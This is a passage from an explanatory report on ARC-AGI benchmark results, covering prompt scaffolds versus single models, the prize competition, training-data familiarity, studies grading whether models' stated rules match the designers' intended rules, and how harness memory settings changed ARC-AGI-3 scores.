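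Land also kept a warning in the judges' prompt that test inputs often introduce something new to which the attempts don't generalise well. This is true of many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, as Land knew from studying them. He removed similar hints from the other prompts, although this one describes how the puzzles are built rather than any particular kind of rule.

### Models that need to be told to reason

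Land's experience can be reconciled with results from earlier scaffolds, such as the reasoning field that nearly doubled DeepSeek V3.2's score. Moghe and Chin had switched off that model's thinking mode, so without the field it had to write the grid straight away. GPT-5.2 at its highest setting writes a long chain of thought whatever the prompt, so an instruction to reason in steps adds nothing.

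Zhang and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation and has better controls. Asking for the rule in a separate step helped GPT-4o slightly but made almost no difference to the two reasoning models. That suggests written steps stop helping once a model reasons by default, but it doesn't confirm Land's stronger claim that they do harm.

Giving a model knowledge is different from giving it steps to follow. Lei and colleagues supplied knowledge in stages, and it helped all four of their reasoning models. Those models were much weaker than GPT-5.2 and were attempting easier puzzles, whose rules a short list could largely cover. They also got a few tries before seeing any of the added knowledge. A designer working with a weak model on puzzles of known kinds may therefore benefit from writing a taxonomy, but a taxonomy was riskier for Land, who was trying to solve the puzzles that the best models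 still failed.

### Poetiq's refinement loop

The solver that held the record shortly before Land's came from the AI company Poetiq and worked differently. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, it has a model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, checks the result and has the model fix the errors. It then combines several independent runs. This refinement loop is much like Berman's first solver, but it uses a newer model.

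ARC Prize tested the version built on Gemini 3 Pro. According to Chollet and colleagues, the loop raised the model's score from 31% to 54%, fixing a third of its failures, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle.

The loop also determines when an answer is good enough to stop. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) says that the system therefore makes fewer than two requests per problem on average. That figure is very unlikely to apply to the version ARC Prize tested, which cost 38 times as much as a plain run of the same model.

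Poetiq also ran the loop on GPT-5.2. Those runs were not ARC Prize's semi-private test, though The Decoder expected the combination to beat all earlier configurations there as well. The leaderboard that Land reproduced in February 2026 lists only the version with Gemini 3 Pro. (His abstract counts that 54.0% as the score of a single model, but his own table correctly lists it as Poetiq's.)

When a reader objected that the method was specific to ARC, Poetiq replied that the solver is specialised but the larger system behind it is meant for general use. An ARC score can't show whether that system works more generally, because ARC puzzles include demonstration pairs to check a program against, and a general system would often have to work without such a check.

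By February, GPT-5.2 on its own was only about one point behind Poetiq's verified score, at a sixteenth of the cost.

### Single models pass the scaffolds

The table shows how ARC-AGI-2 scores on ARC Prize's leaderboard rose in about a year. The dates are those of the leaderboard entries or the reports that give the scores.

| Date | System | Scaffold | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Grok-4 | none | 16.0 |
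| 2025 | Grok-4 | Berman's English instructions | 29.4 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | none | 37.6 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Poetiq's loop | 54 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | none | 54.2 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Land's solver | 72.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | none | 89.2 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | none | 92.5 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | none | 95.0 |
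| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | none | 95.8 |

Through February 2026, the best scaffolds were 13 to 19 points ahead of the single models listed beside them. Land expected this lead to shrink and wrote that new models had already narrowed it since he submitted his solver in December. On the public puzzles, Imbue measured Gemini 3.1 Pro at 88.1% without a scaffold, compared with 76.1% for Land's solver. But the same model solved only 71 of the 120 puzzles (59%) with Kankariya and Arık's baseline prompt, so such scores depend heavily on settings.

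Scaffolds also improved. Imbue's code evolution raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score to 95.1% on the public puzzles, and IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, lists a system from Confluence Lab at 97.9% in April 2026. But GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% without a scaffold, so a scaffold can now add at most about four points, or five puzzles out of 120.

Cheaper models matched or beat earlier scores within months. According to ARC Prize, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 72.9% in September 2026, the same as Land's combination of three models in February. In August, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4%, beating the December score of Claude Opus 4.5, then the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified. But some new models still scored much lower. Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 23.5% in October, and an NVIDIA model released that month scored 1.9%.

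### From 24% to 91% without a commercial model

The prize competition gives separate evidence, because entrants can't use the models in the table above. The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* forbid internet access during the test and require winners to publish their code. ARC Prize decides the result using only private puzzles, which it never sends to any company.

The 2025 contest had 1,455 teams, and the top three scored 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%. The winners, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget of NVIDIA, fine-tuned a small language model with 4 billion parameters. Chollet and colleagues credit their result to the large numbers of synthetic puzzles they made for training and to test-time training, in which the program briefly retrains the model on each new puzzle's demonstration pairs before asking for an answer. The winning entry cost $0.20 per puzzle to run.

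The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another entrant's model, which has about 200 million parameters and needed far more training data than the public puzzles provided. Its developers wrote programs that generated more than 2.3 million ARC-like puzzles, using symmetry, paths through the grid and cellular automata, in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. The developers' choice of puzzle types plays the same part as a hand-written list of transformations, except that the model learns it in training instead of reading it in a prompt. The competition allowed 12 hours on four graphics processors for 240 puzzles, or three minutes each.

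A hand-built solver with no neural network also did surprisingly well. Case and Danger describe the solver, AlexNot, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). It searches for short programs that reproduce the demonstration pairs, helped by pattern-matchers based on core knowledge. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. When Case and Danger combined it with NVIDIA's winning entry from 2025, the combination scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, so the two solvers evidently solved partly different puzzles.

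Scores were much higher in the 2026 competition, whose results ARC Prize released on 4 December. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private puzzles and that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms the winning score. Neither article explains how Chen's system works. Faisal credits the year's overall progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, a broader term that includes test-time training. Better open-weight models may also have helped, since their leaderboard scores had risen so much.

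Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of the model that won in 2025, that scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its developers trained it from scratch instead of starting from a language model, so training on general text can't explain its score, though training on ARC-like puzzles could.

Some of the semi-private puzzles may have leaked, but Chen's 91.25% on the private ones shows that a very high score on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't require leaked puzzles, though it may still require a lot of practice on puzzles like those in the test.

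### What the models had already learned about ARC

ARC Prize found evidence that commercial models have had such practice. When its staff tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid". These are the correct ARC colours for 3 and 6, but ARC Prize's prompt doesn't mention ARC or colours and gives the model only lists of numbers. The pairing is arbitrary, so the model can't have worked it out from the puzzle. Even if it had known the ten colours and matched them to digits at random, it would have had only about a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right.

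Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data are well represented in the model's training. They call the consequence a new kind of overfitting, in which a model trained on enough public puzzles can do well on hidden ones if they are similar enough. They believe this has happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize (2025) adds that it can't tell whether this was deliberate and isn't sure how much it helps.

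The colour code by itself helps very little, since knowing that 3 is green doesn't reveal any rule. But a model that has learned the code may also have learned from the same material which transformations are common, how designers combine them, and how test inputs differ from the demonstrations. Its score would still count as unaided, even though a prompt containing the same information would count as a scaffold.

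This also weakens one of Land's arguments. His solver scored 94.5% on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, which he calls a fully blind test because he had not used ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to design the solver. But he did use the ARC-AGI-2 training puzzles, many of which come from ARC-AGI-1, and the models inside the solver had probably been trained on many more. Although Land had not seen the hidden puzzles, he had designed the solver using similar ones.

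Familiarity can't fully explain the rise, though, because more thinking raised scores considerably within the same family of models. In Land's copy of the leaderboard, GPT-5.2 scored 43.3% at its high reasoning setting and 52.9% at the one above it, while GPT-5.2 Pro rose from 38.5% at medium to 54.2% at high. If the models were mainly recalling answers, extra thinking should have made much less difference. They may have recalled the parts of a rule, which they then had to combine and check.

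The models' reasoning often looks like a scaffold's loop. Chollet and colleagues quote passages in which Claude Opus 4.5 finds that a solution fails a constraint and then re-examines the grid. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 to solve the same puzzle. In December 2025, ARC Prize predicted that companies would build refinement loops like Poetiq's into their own systems. Leaderboard results since then are consistent with that prediction, but companies rarely disclose enough about their systems to confirm it. If the prediction was right, scaffolds lost their lead partly because the companies' own systems had begun to run the same kind of loop.

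Some small systems can solve a fraction of the puzzles with no earlier exposure to ARC. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is a network of 76,000 parameters that starts from random values on every puzzle and learns only from that puzzle, by searching for the shortest description of its grids. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and about 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Contamination can't have contributed to those scores, but they are far below 95%.

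ARC Prize considers the progress real but limited. It says reasoning models can adapt to some extent to problems beyond what they have learned, and notes that they also reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But it argues that they still need training in the general area of a problem and a way to check answers. ARC-AGI-2 now offers both, with more than a thousand public puzzles to learn from and demonstration pairs to test each rule against. A score of 95% is therefore good evidence that a model can solve new puzzles of a familiar kind, but much weaker evidence that it can solve kinds of problem without published practice material.

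## Whether a correct grid comes from the intended rule

A score of 95% on ARC-AGI-2 measures how many grids a model got right, but a model can produce a correct grid without finding the rule the puzzle's designer had in mind. Psychologists call what a system does on a test its *performance* and the underlying ability its *competence*. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet the test's standard under ideal conditions. Performance can exceed competence, as when a student cheats, or fall short of it, as when a student who knows the subject panics.

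Ordinary ARC puzzles make it hard to tell whether a correct grid comes from the intended rule. Data sets of this kind supply the correct grids but not the rules behind them, as Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) wrote puzzles better suited to testing this. They chose 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", and wrote ten easy puzzles around each, with three test inputs per puzzle. A solver who understands "same and different" should solve most of its ten puzzles, whether they compare shapes, the directions of lines or two halves of a grid. With three tries per input, people solved about 91% and GPT-4 about 19%.

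### Grading the rule as well as the grid

Two years later, the best models produced about as many correct grids as people. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on all 480 ConceptARC test inputs. Each model had one try per input and had to state its rule in words along with the grid. The researchers compared these rules with unpublished ones that Moskvichev and colleagues had collected from people.

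Members of the team read the rules and gave each one of three grades, which the toy puzzle can illustrate.

| Grade | Meaning | Example for the toy puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Fits the demonstration pairs and uses the designer's concept | Move red until it touches grey |
| Unintended | Fits the demonstration pairs but uses some other pattern | Move the 2 to just left of the largest number |
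| Wrong | Fails on the demonstration pairs | Move red two cells right |

The unintended rule works only because grey happens to have the code 5. If the grey cell were blue, which has the code 1, the rule would fail.

Gemini made this kind of mistake on a real puzzle, where the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Its rule was to sort the shapes by number of cells, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fitted every demonstration pair but gave a wrong grid on the test. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude instead took the least common colours and chose the one with the second-smallest number, which gave the right answer.

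The grades involve judgement. When four people independently graded the same 192 rules, pairs of graders agreed on about 85% of them on average.

### Text, images, tools and effort

The researchers graded o3's rules in eight settings, with low or medium reasoning effort and with or without the ability to run Python. The last column below, calculated from their figures, is the share of all 480 inputs for which o3 gave the intended rule, whether or not its grid was correct. All figures are percentages.

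| Input and effort | Python | Correct grids | Of these: intended | Unintended | Wrong | Intended rule, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, low | no | 68.3 | 72.3 | 19.2 | 8.5 | 54 |
| Text, medium | no | 77.1 | 68.4 | 22.4 | 9.2 | 55 |
| Text, low | yes | 67.9 | 67.5 | 24.2 | 8.3 | 48 |
| Text, medium | yes | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 57 |
| Images, low | no | 6.7 | 81.3 | 3.1 | 15.6 | 32 |
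| Images, medium | no | 5.6 | 55.6 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 30 |
| Images, low | yes | 18.1 | 79.3 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 38 |
| Images, medium | yes | 29.2 | 70.0 | 19.3 | 10.7 | 40 |

With text, o3's stated rule was unintended or wrong for between 27% and 33% of its correct grids, so its score overstated how often it had found the intended rule. With images, the score understated this. At medium effort without Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 30% of the inputs but produced correct grids for only 5.6%, often because it misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. Python raised the share of correct grids by 24 points but the share of intended rules by only about 10, so most of its benefit came from better reading and drawing of grids.

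Scores based on grids alone can also misrank models. With text input, medium reasoning effort and access to Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right and Claude got 55.0%, but both stated the intended rule for about 57% of the inputs. Answers in the wrong format account for about four percentage points of the gap in grid scores, and many of Claude's other failures came from misapplying a good rule. Gemini got more grids right than Claude, at 60.4%, but stated the intended rule for only 46% of the inputs.

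More reasoning effort did not reliably lead to better rules. When o3 worked from text without Python, raising its effort from low to medium added 9 points to its score but only one point to its share of intended rules. Wrong rules fell from about 25% of all inputs to 17%, while unintended ones rose from 21% to 28%. The extra effort seems mostly to have helped o3 find some rule that fitted. With Python, the same change raised the share of intended rules from 48% to 57%. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few points mean little. When the researchers ran 48 of the inputs three times, a model's rule got the same grade in all three runs only about 55% of the time.

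The grade given to a model's rule helps predict whether its grid will be right. At medium effort, with text input and Python tools, o3 got the grid right 96% of the time when its rule was intended and 55% of the time when it was unintended. Some difference is inevitable because the designer's rule defines the right answer. The figures also show that an unintended rule can work on one test input and fail on another.

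### Whether the stated rule is the one the model used

A model might describe a different method from the one it used to produce its grid. Beger and colleagues checked for this by comparing each rule the model stated with its accompanying grid. With text input, the rule correctly described the model's own grid in 92% to 98% of the cases they could judge, including those where the grid was wrong. The descriptions were therefore rarely careless, but this doesn't establish that the rule produced the grid, because the model reasons before writing either and could invent a rule to suit a grid it already has.

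A second experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on stated rules. The researchers replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&", which leaves the puzzles unchanged. GPT-5.2's score on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 fell from 77% and 81% in two runs to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. A solver that relied only on the intended rules would not need digits. But the model may also read unfamiliar symbols less accurately, so the drop is an upper limit on how much rules about numbers contributed to the original scores.

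### How good people's rules are

Beger and colleagues report that about 7% of people's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 27% of o3's. The comparison is uncertain because the rules for another 19% of people's correct grids were missing or too vague to grade. If all of those counted as unintended or wrong, the figure for people would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. Excluding them gives 9%, which is probably closer to the truth, since a vague description doesn't mean that someone had the wrong idea.

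The sample of human rules is also skewed towards good ones. Moskvichev and colleagues asked participants for a rule only after a correct answer, and they excluded 55 of the 482 participants for empty or nonsensical explanations such as "Nice".

People also saw coloured grids, while the models in this comparison read digits. o3's results suggest that the input format matters. At medium effort without Python, 34% of its fitting rules were unintended when it read text, but only 16% when it saw images. The difference was much smaller when averaged over the concepts for all three models, at 30% for text and 27% for images. Nobody has tested whether people given rows of digits would sort colours by number too.

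LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) show in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* that people infer wrong rules. They took thousands of wrong answers to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and looked for a program that would produce each one. A language model proposed small edits to a correct program, and the researchers kept an edited program only if it reproduced the wrong grid exactly. They found a program for 49% of the people's wrong answers and for 51% to 63% of those from two open-weight reasoning models.

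In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the odd one out, which turns red. The most common wrong answer matched a program that turns the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two demonstration pairs but not the third. About 21% of the human errors that the researchers could reproduce matched a rule that fitted only some of the pairs. Such rules fitted the first pairs on the screen more often than the last ones, so people may have stopped checking once a rule seemed good enough.

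### When more than one rule fits

An unintended rule may also be a good one. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the assumption that a model lacks competence whenever its method differs from a person's. If a model learns a general procedure for addition that no human uses, it can still add. In their view, competence depends on whether the method is general and flexible.

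By that standard, rules about colour numbers fail, because they break when someone recolours the grid. Some other rules that Beger and colleagues graded as unintended are harder to dismiss. In a puzzle about removing magenta cells that lie outside a shape, Gemini's rule was to delete any magenta cell next to a black area that reaches the edge of the grid. Programmers often use this kind of test to decide what is outside a shape. It goes wrong on thick magenta objects, whose inner cells don't touch any black, but it is far more general than sorting colours by number. The researchers don't call unintended rules incorrect. They argue that people and AI systems will understand each other better if the systems use human concepts, which is a reason to want the intended rules even where unintended ones work.

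*ARCANA* (2026) describes a newer test of abstraction and analogy whose designers reduce the ambiguity by adding or changing examples to exclude any alternative rule they notice. If several rules still fit, they accept only the answer from the rule that best matches human thinking. This convention is reasonable, but a solver can fail under it even though its rule fits every example.

How often this happens is uncertain. LeGris and colleagues found that only 1.7% of the human errors they reproduced matched a rule that fitted every demonstration pair, compared with 6.7% for Qwen3.5-27B, the stronger of their two models. In the ConceptARC study, though, 52% of o3's wrong grids came with a fitting but unintended rule when it used text, medium effort and Python. The models and puzzles differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the method. LeGris and colleagues searched only for programs a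 few edits away from the correct one, so they could miss a very different rule, such as sorting shapes by colour number when the intended rule is "remove the top and bottom objects".

### Five uses of the same rule

Another way to test competence is to see whether a solver can use a rule for more than one purpose. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues found that models defined concepts correctly 94% of the time but often failed to use them. In *PotARCin* (2026), Beger and colleagues adapted the idea to the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and gave models five tests besides the ordinary one.

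1. *Definition.* The model writes the rule as a Python program, which has to work on about 300 grids.
2. *Classification.* It sees five new pairs and has to judge correctly whether each one follows the rule.
3. *Generation.* It invents a new pair that follows the rule.
4. *Editing.* It receives a pair that breaks the rule and repairs it, without changing more than 70% of either grid.
5. *Inversion.* It receives an output grid and finds an input that would lead to it.

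A program that implements the designer's rule checks the answers, so several answers can be correct in the last three tests. The table gives the percentage of puzzles passed, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Ordinary test | Definition | Classification | Generation | Editing | Inversion | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 88.0 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 58.2 |
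| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 71.5 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 83.8 | 77.2 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 46.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 56.6 | 42.4 | 64.6 | 68.6 | 76.6 | 20.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 71.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 38.6 |

The score for passing all five tests was lower than the ordinary score by between 25 points (Kimi) and 52 points (MiniMax). Kimi had the lowest ordinary score, 24 points below Claude's, but passed all five tests about as often as Claude did. Having to pass all five accounts for much of the drop by itself.

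To measure what the variety of tests added, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed all five tests. Repeating each test once exposed at least one failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% when they gave it a single kind of test five times. Most of the failures therefore came from ordinary unreliability, and the variety of tests exposed a few more.

Beger and colleagues also report that models often contradict their own correct programs, and they treat this as direct evidence of Potemkin-like failure. When a model's program was right but its answer on another test was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. That figure is low almost by definition, since a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer. The rate at which models with a correct program failed the other tests is more informative. By the paper's counts, they failed on 16% of the generated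 pairs, 10% of the inversions and 7% of the individual classification judgements. On the 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote by hand, the rates were 40%, 30% and 19%, though these are based on only 128 correct programs.

A model that can write the correct program usually applies the rule correctly elsewhere on familiar puzzles, but much less reliably on new ones. Each test took place in a separate session, so these failures may mean that the model inferred a different rule the second time, not that it broke the first one.

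Models were worst at spotting mistakes that people had made. On the new puzzles, they accepted between 47% and 71% of the wrong pairs based on human errors, and far fewer of most other kinds. People's errors often follow a rule close to the right one, so a model that had only roughly identified the rule would miss them. The researchers acknowledge that some of these pairs might also be valid under another rule that fits the demonstrations.

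The researchers also had to decide how far a rule should extend. In one puzzle, every grid is 3 by 3, each row contains one grey cell, and the position of that cell determines the row's new colour. An earlier collection of example-generating programs extended this rule to grids of any width by dividing each row into three regions. When the researchers tested the models' programs on the collection's broader versions of the puzzles, only about 3% passed. They did not count this against the models, because nothing in the demonstration pairs suggests such extensions.

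### How models group puzzles internally

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, examined the models' internal states as well as their answers. They needed many more puzzles than ConceptARC's 160, so they wrote a program that builds them from three parts. A *layout* arranges the objects, a *selector* picks out some of them, and an *action* changes those. For example, a layout might contain a yellow frame with red dots inside and around it. The selector "objects inside the frame" and the action "recolour green" then make a puzzle about inside and outside. With a selector for objects above a reference object, the same action makes a puzzle about above and below.

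The researchers generated 100 puzzles for each of the 16 concepts. Each puzzle had three demonstration pairs and ten test inputs. They checked all 1,600 puzzles by hand and corrected the 6% that were ambiguous or inconsistent. An annotator who did not know the intended concepts identified them correctly for 97% of the puzzles.

Testing a model on ten inputs per puzzle is much stricter than testing it on the usual one. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the eight open-weight language models tested, got 63% of the individual grids right. It solved at least one of the ten inputs on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. Some of the failures are surely slips, since a model can infer a rule and still misplace a cell. But a single correct grid from this model was weak evidence that it could apply the rule reliably.

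To study the internal states, the researchers used the fact that each layer of a language model turns the text it has read into a long list of numbers. They recorded this list just after the model had read the third demonstration pair, when it had all the evidence about the rule but had not yet seen a test input. They averaged the lists over eight different sets of demonstrations for the same puzzle, then measured

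$$\Pr\big[\,d(h_i, h_j) < d(h_i, h_k)\,\big]$$

Here h is a puzzle's averaged list, and d is the distance between two lists, based on the angle between them. Puzzles i and j share a label, such as the action "recolour", and puzzle k has a different one. If the label were unrelated to how the model represents puzzles, the result would be 50%.

The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-27B at the layer where grouping by action was strongest. It also includes VARC, a small image-based network trained only on these puzzles.

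| Label | Qwen3.5-27B (%) | VARC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 73.4 | 86.2 |
| Concept | 64.5 | 70.8 |
| Layout | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| Selector | 57.7 | 54.8 |

Both models grouped puzzles more by what happens to the objects (the action) than by the concept behind the puzzle. In Qwen, layout mattered most in the early layers, but action mattered more in later ones. Puzzles with the same action might be grouped together only because they look alike, so the researchers repeated the measurement comparing only visually similar puzzles. Under this restriction, the figure for action fell only slightly, to 71.6%, while simple visual features, such as object counts and colours, gave 60%.

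Eight of the 16 concepts are themselves operations, such as "copy" and "clean up", which makes concept and action harder to distinguish. But action was even more prominent among the other eight, at 76%.

### What this means for lists of operations

The ten actions in Lei and colleagues' prompts and most of the functions in Tan and Motani's toolbox are operations, such as recolouring, moving and cropping. If models already group puzzles by operation, they can readily use such a list, but it may add little to what they already have. A model that already represents a puzzle as one about recolouring doesn't need a prompt to suggest recolouring, though it may need help deciding which objects to recolour.

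The scores on the generated puzzles support the same conclusion. Qwen3.5-27B got 83% of the grids right for "center" and 81% for "extend to boundary", but only 36% for "same and different" and 40% for "order", which require comparing objects. It scored lowest on "count", at 33%, but this may be partly due to how these puzzles display the count, since the model got 91% on the original ConceptARC counting puzzles.

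LeGris and colleagues found a similar pattern in wrong answers. The most common error, at 45% of the human errors they could reproduce, was applying the right operation using the wrong property, such as turning the rightmost shape red instead of the odd one out. Only 11% came from choosing a different kind of transformation. Using the wrong property was also the most common error in every model setting they tested, at 43% to 64%. These figures probably exaggerate the pattern, because small edits to a correct program tend to leave its main operation in place.

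A list of ways to choose objects, such as picking the largest, the odd one out or those inside a frame, might therefore help more than a list of operations. Lei and colleagues' second stage came closer to this by supplying properties, relations and counts.

The internal evidence for this idea is only suggestive. The model may have the information about selectors despite their low figure, because a distance over the whole list mostly reflects whatever varies most. Mondorf and colleagues also stress that their results are correlational. They did not alter the internal states to see whether the answers changed, so the model might group puzzles by action without using that grouping to solve them.

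### Whether scaffolds lead to better rules

The studies of hypothesis prompts, transformation lists, search loops and agent teams in earlier sections compared scores, but none graded a model's rules both with and without the scaffold.

Xu and colleagues came closest to answering this question in 2023. They accepted far more of GPT-4's explanations as correct when they gave it lists of objects instead of plain text, but their samples were small and they marked the explanations leniently.

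The other partial comparison is o3 with and without Python. With images, Python increased the share of intended rules by 6 points at low effort and 10 at medium effort. With text, it lowered the share by about 6 points at low effort and raised it by about 3 at medium effort. A tool for running code is only one part of most scaffolds, and o3 did not have to use it, so these results are little evidence about the effect of a search loop or a written list.

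Researchers could test this directly by running ConceptARC with and without a scaffold such as Moghe and Chin's orchestrator, then having people grade the rules without knowing which condition each came from. The outcome is hard to predict because most of these scaffolds select rules by checking them against the demonstration pairs. This check removes wrong rules, but unintended rules pass it by definition. In Moghe and Chin's border puzzle, all five of the pipeline's programs passed with a rule that did arithmetic on colour numbers.

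## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses and two scores

An ordinary ARC puzzle has all the evidence about the rule in the prompt, but in ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, a solver has to gather the evidence by playing an unfamiliar game. Its score therefore depends on how much it remembers from one move to the next, which depends partly on the harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with one harness in September 2026 and 99.9% with another, and the harnesses differed in what the model could remember.

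### Games without instructions

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The prompt in the *ARC-AGI-3* launch report tells a model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. The model has to discover what the keys do, what counts as winning and how to win.

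The toy puzzle could become a game of this kind. The player sees 2 0 0 0 5 0. One key moves the red cell right, another moves it left, and the level ends when red touches grey. A player who presses the first key and sees 0 2 0 0 5 0 has learned what the key does but does not yet know the goal. A real game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far.

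The designers relied only on core knowledge and left out numbers, letters and conventions such as green for "go". They made 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The public games are deliberately easier than the hidden ones and mostly work differently, because ARC Prize believes that the hidden puzzles in its older sets were too similar to the public ones. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level.

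### Counting moves

ARC Prize scores a solver by how few actions it needs compared with people. Only moves in the game count, so thinking and running code are free. If a solver takes *a* actions to finish a level and the human baseline is *h*, the score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. A solver that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline, so in practice a completed level earns at least 4%.

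Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a model matches people on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.25}{15} = 15\%$$

A further cap limits the game's score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 40%, so a shortcut on one level can't make up for failing others.

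OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, not 100%. Many testers didn't finish every game, and the baseline leaves out people who failed a level. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games.

### What the model forgot between moves

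In spring 2026, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why they did so badly (*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). In one game, the player copies a pattern by turning a bucket to the right angle and then dipping it in paint. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it, but it never combined the two. In another game, it finished the first level in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what clicking did, much as a model can produce a correct grid with the wrong rule. That level happened to be solvable despite the mistake, but the theory failed on the next one.

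GPT-5.5, by contrast, often described the right idea and then abandoned it, comparing one game in turn to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize concluded that the model had trouble condensing its observations into a theory it could act on.

In July, OpenAI put much of the blame for its models' scores on the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol, the version OpenAI tested, could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so the model could see at most about 42 frames, while the sixth level of one public game takes people about 50 actions.

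OpenAI changed two settings, both of which it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and *compaction* summarises a long conversation instead of deleting its beginning. With both switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI gives no separate score for each setting, so how much each contributed is unknown.

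The result makes ARC Prize's diagnosis of GPT-5.5 less certain. A model that keeps losing its record of why it chose a theory might well keep changing theories. But OpenAI tested the settings on a newer model, so this is only a plausible explanation. Even with memory, the score of 38.3% is still below OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

### Two official scores

ARC Prize has since reported results from two harnesses. The *Standard harness* gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It lets the model choose notes to keep throughout the game but does not preserve its private reasoning. The *Provider Adapter* uses the model developer's own context-management features. It preserves the reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

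The table gives GPT-6 Astra's scores on the semi-private games and the total cost of each run, to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Adapter score (%) | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,300 | $18,100 |
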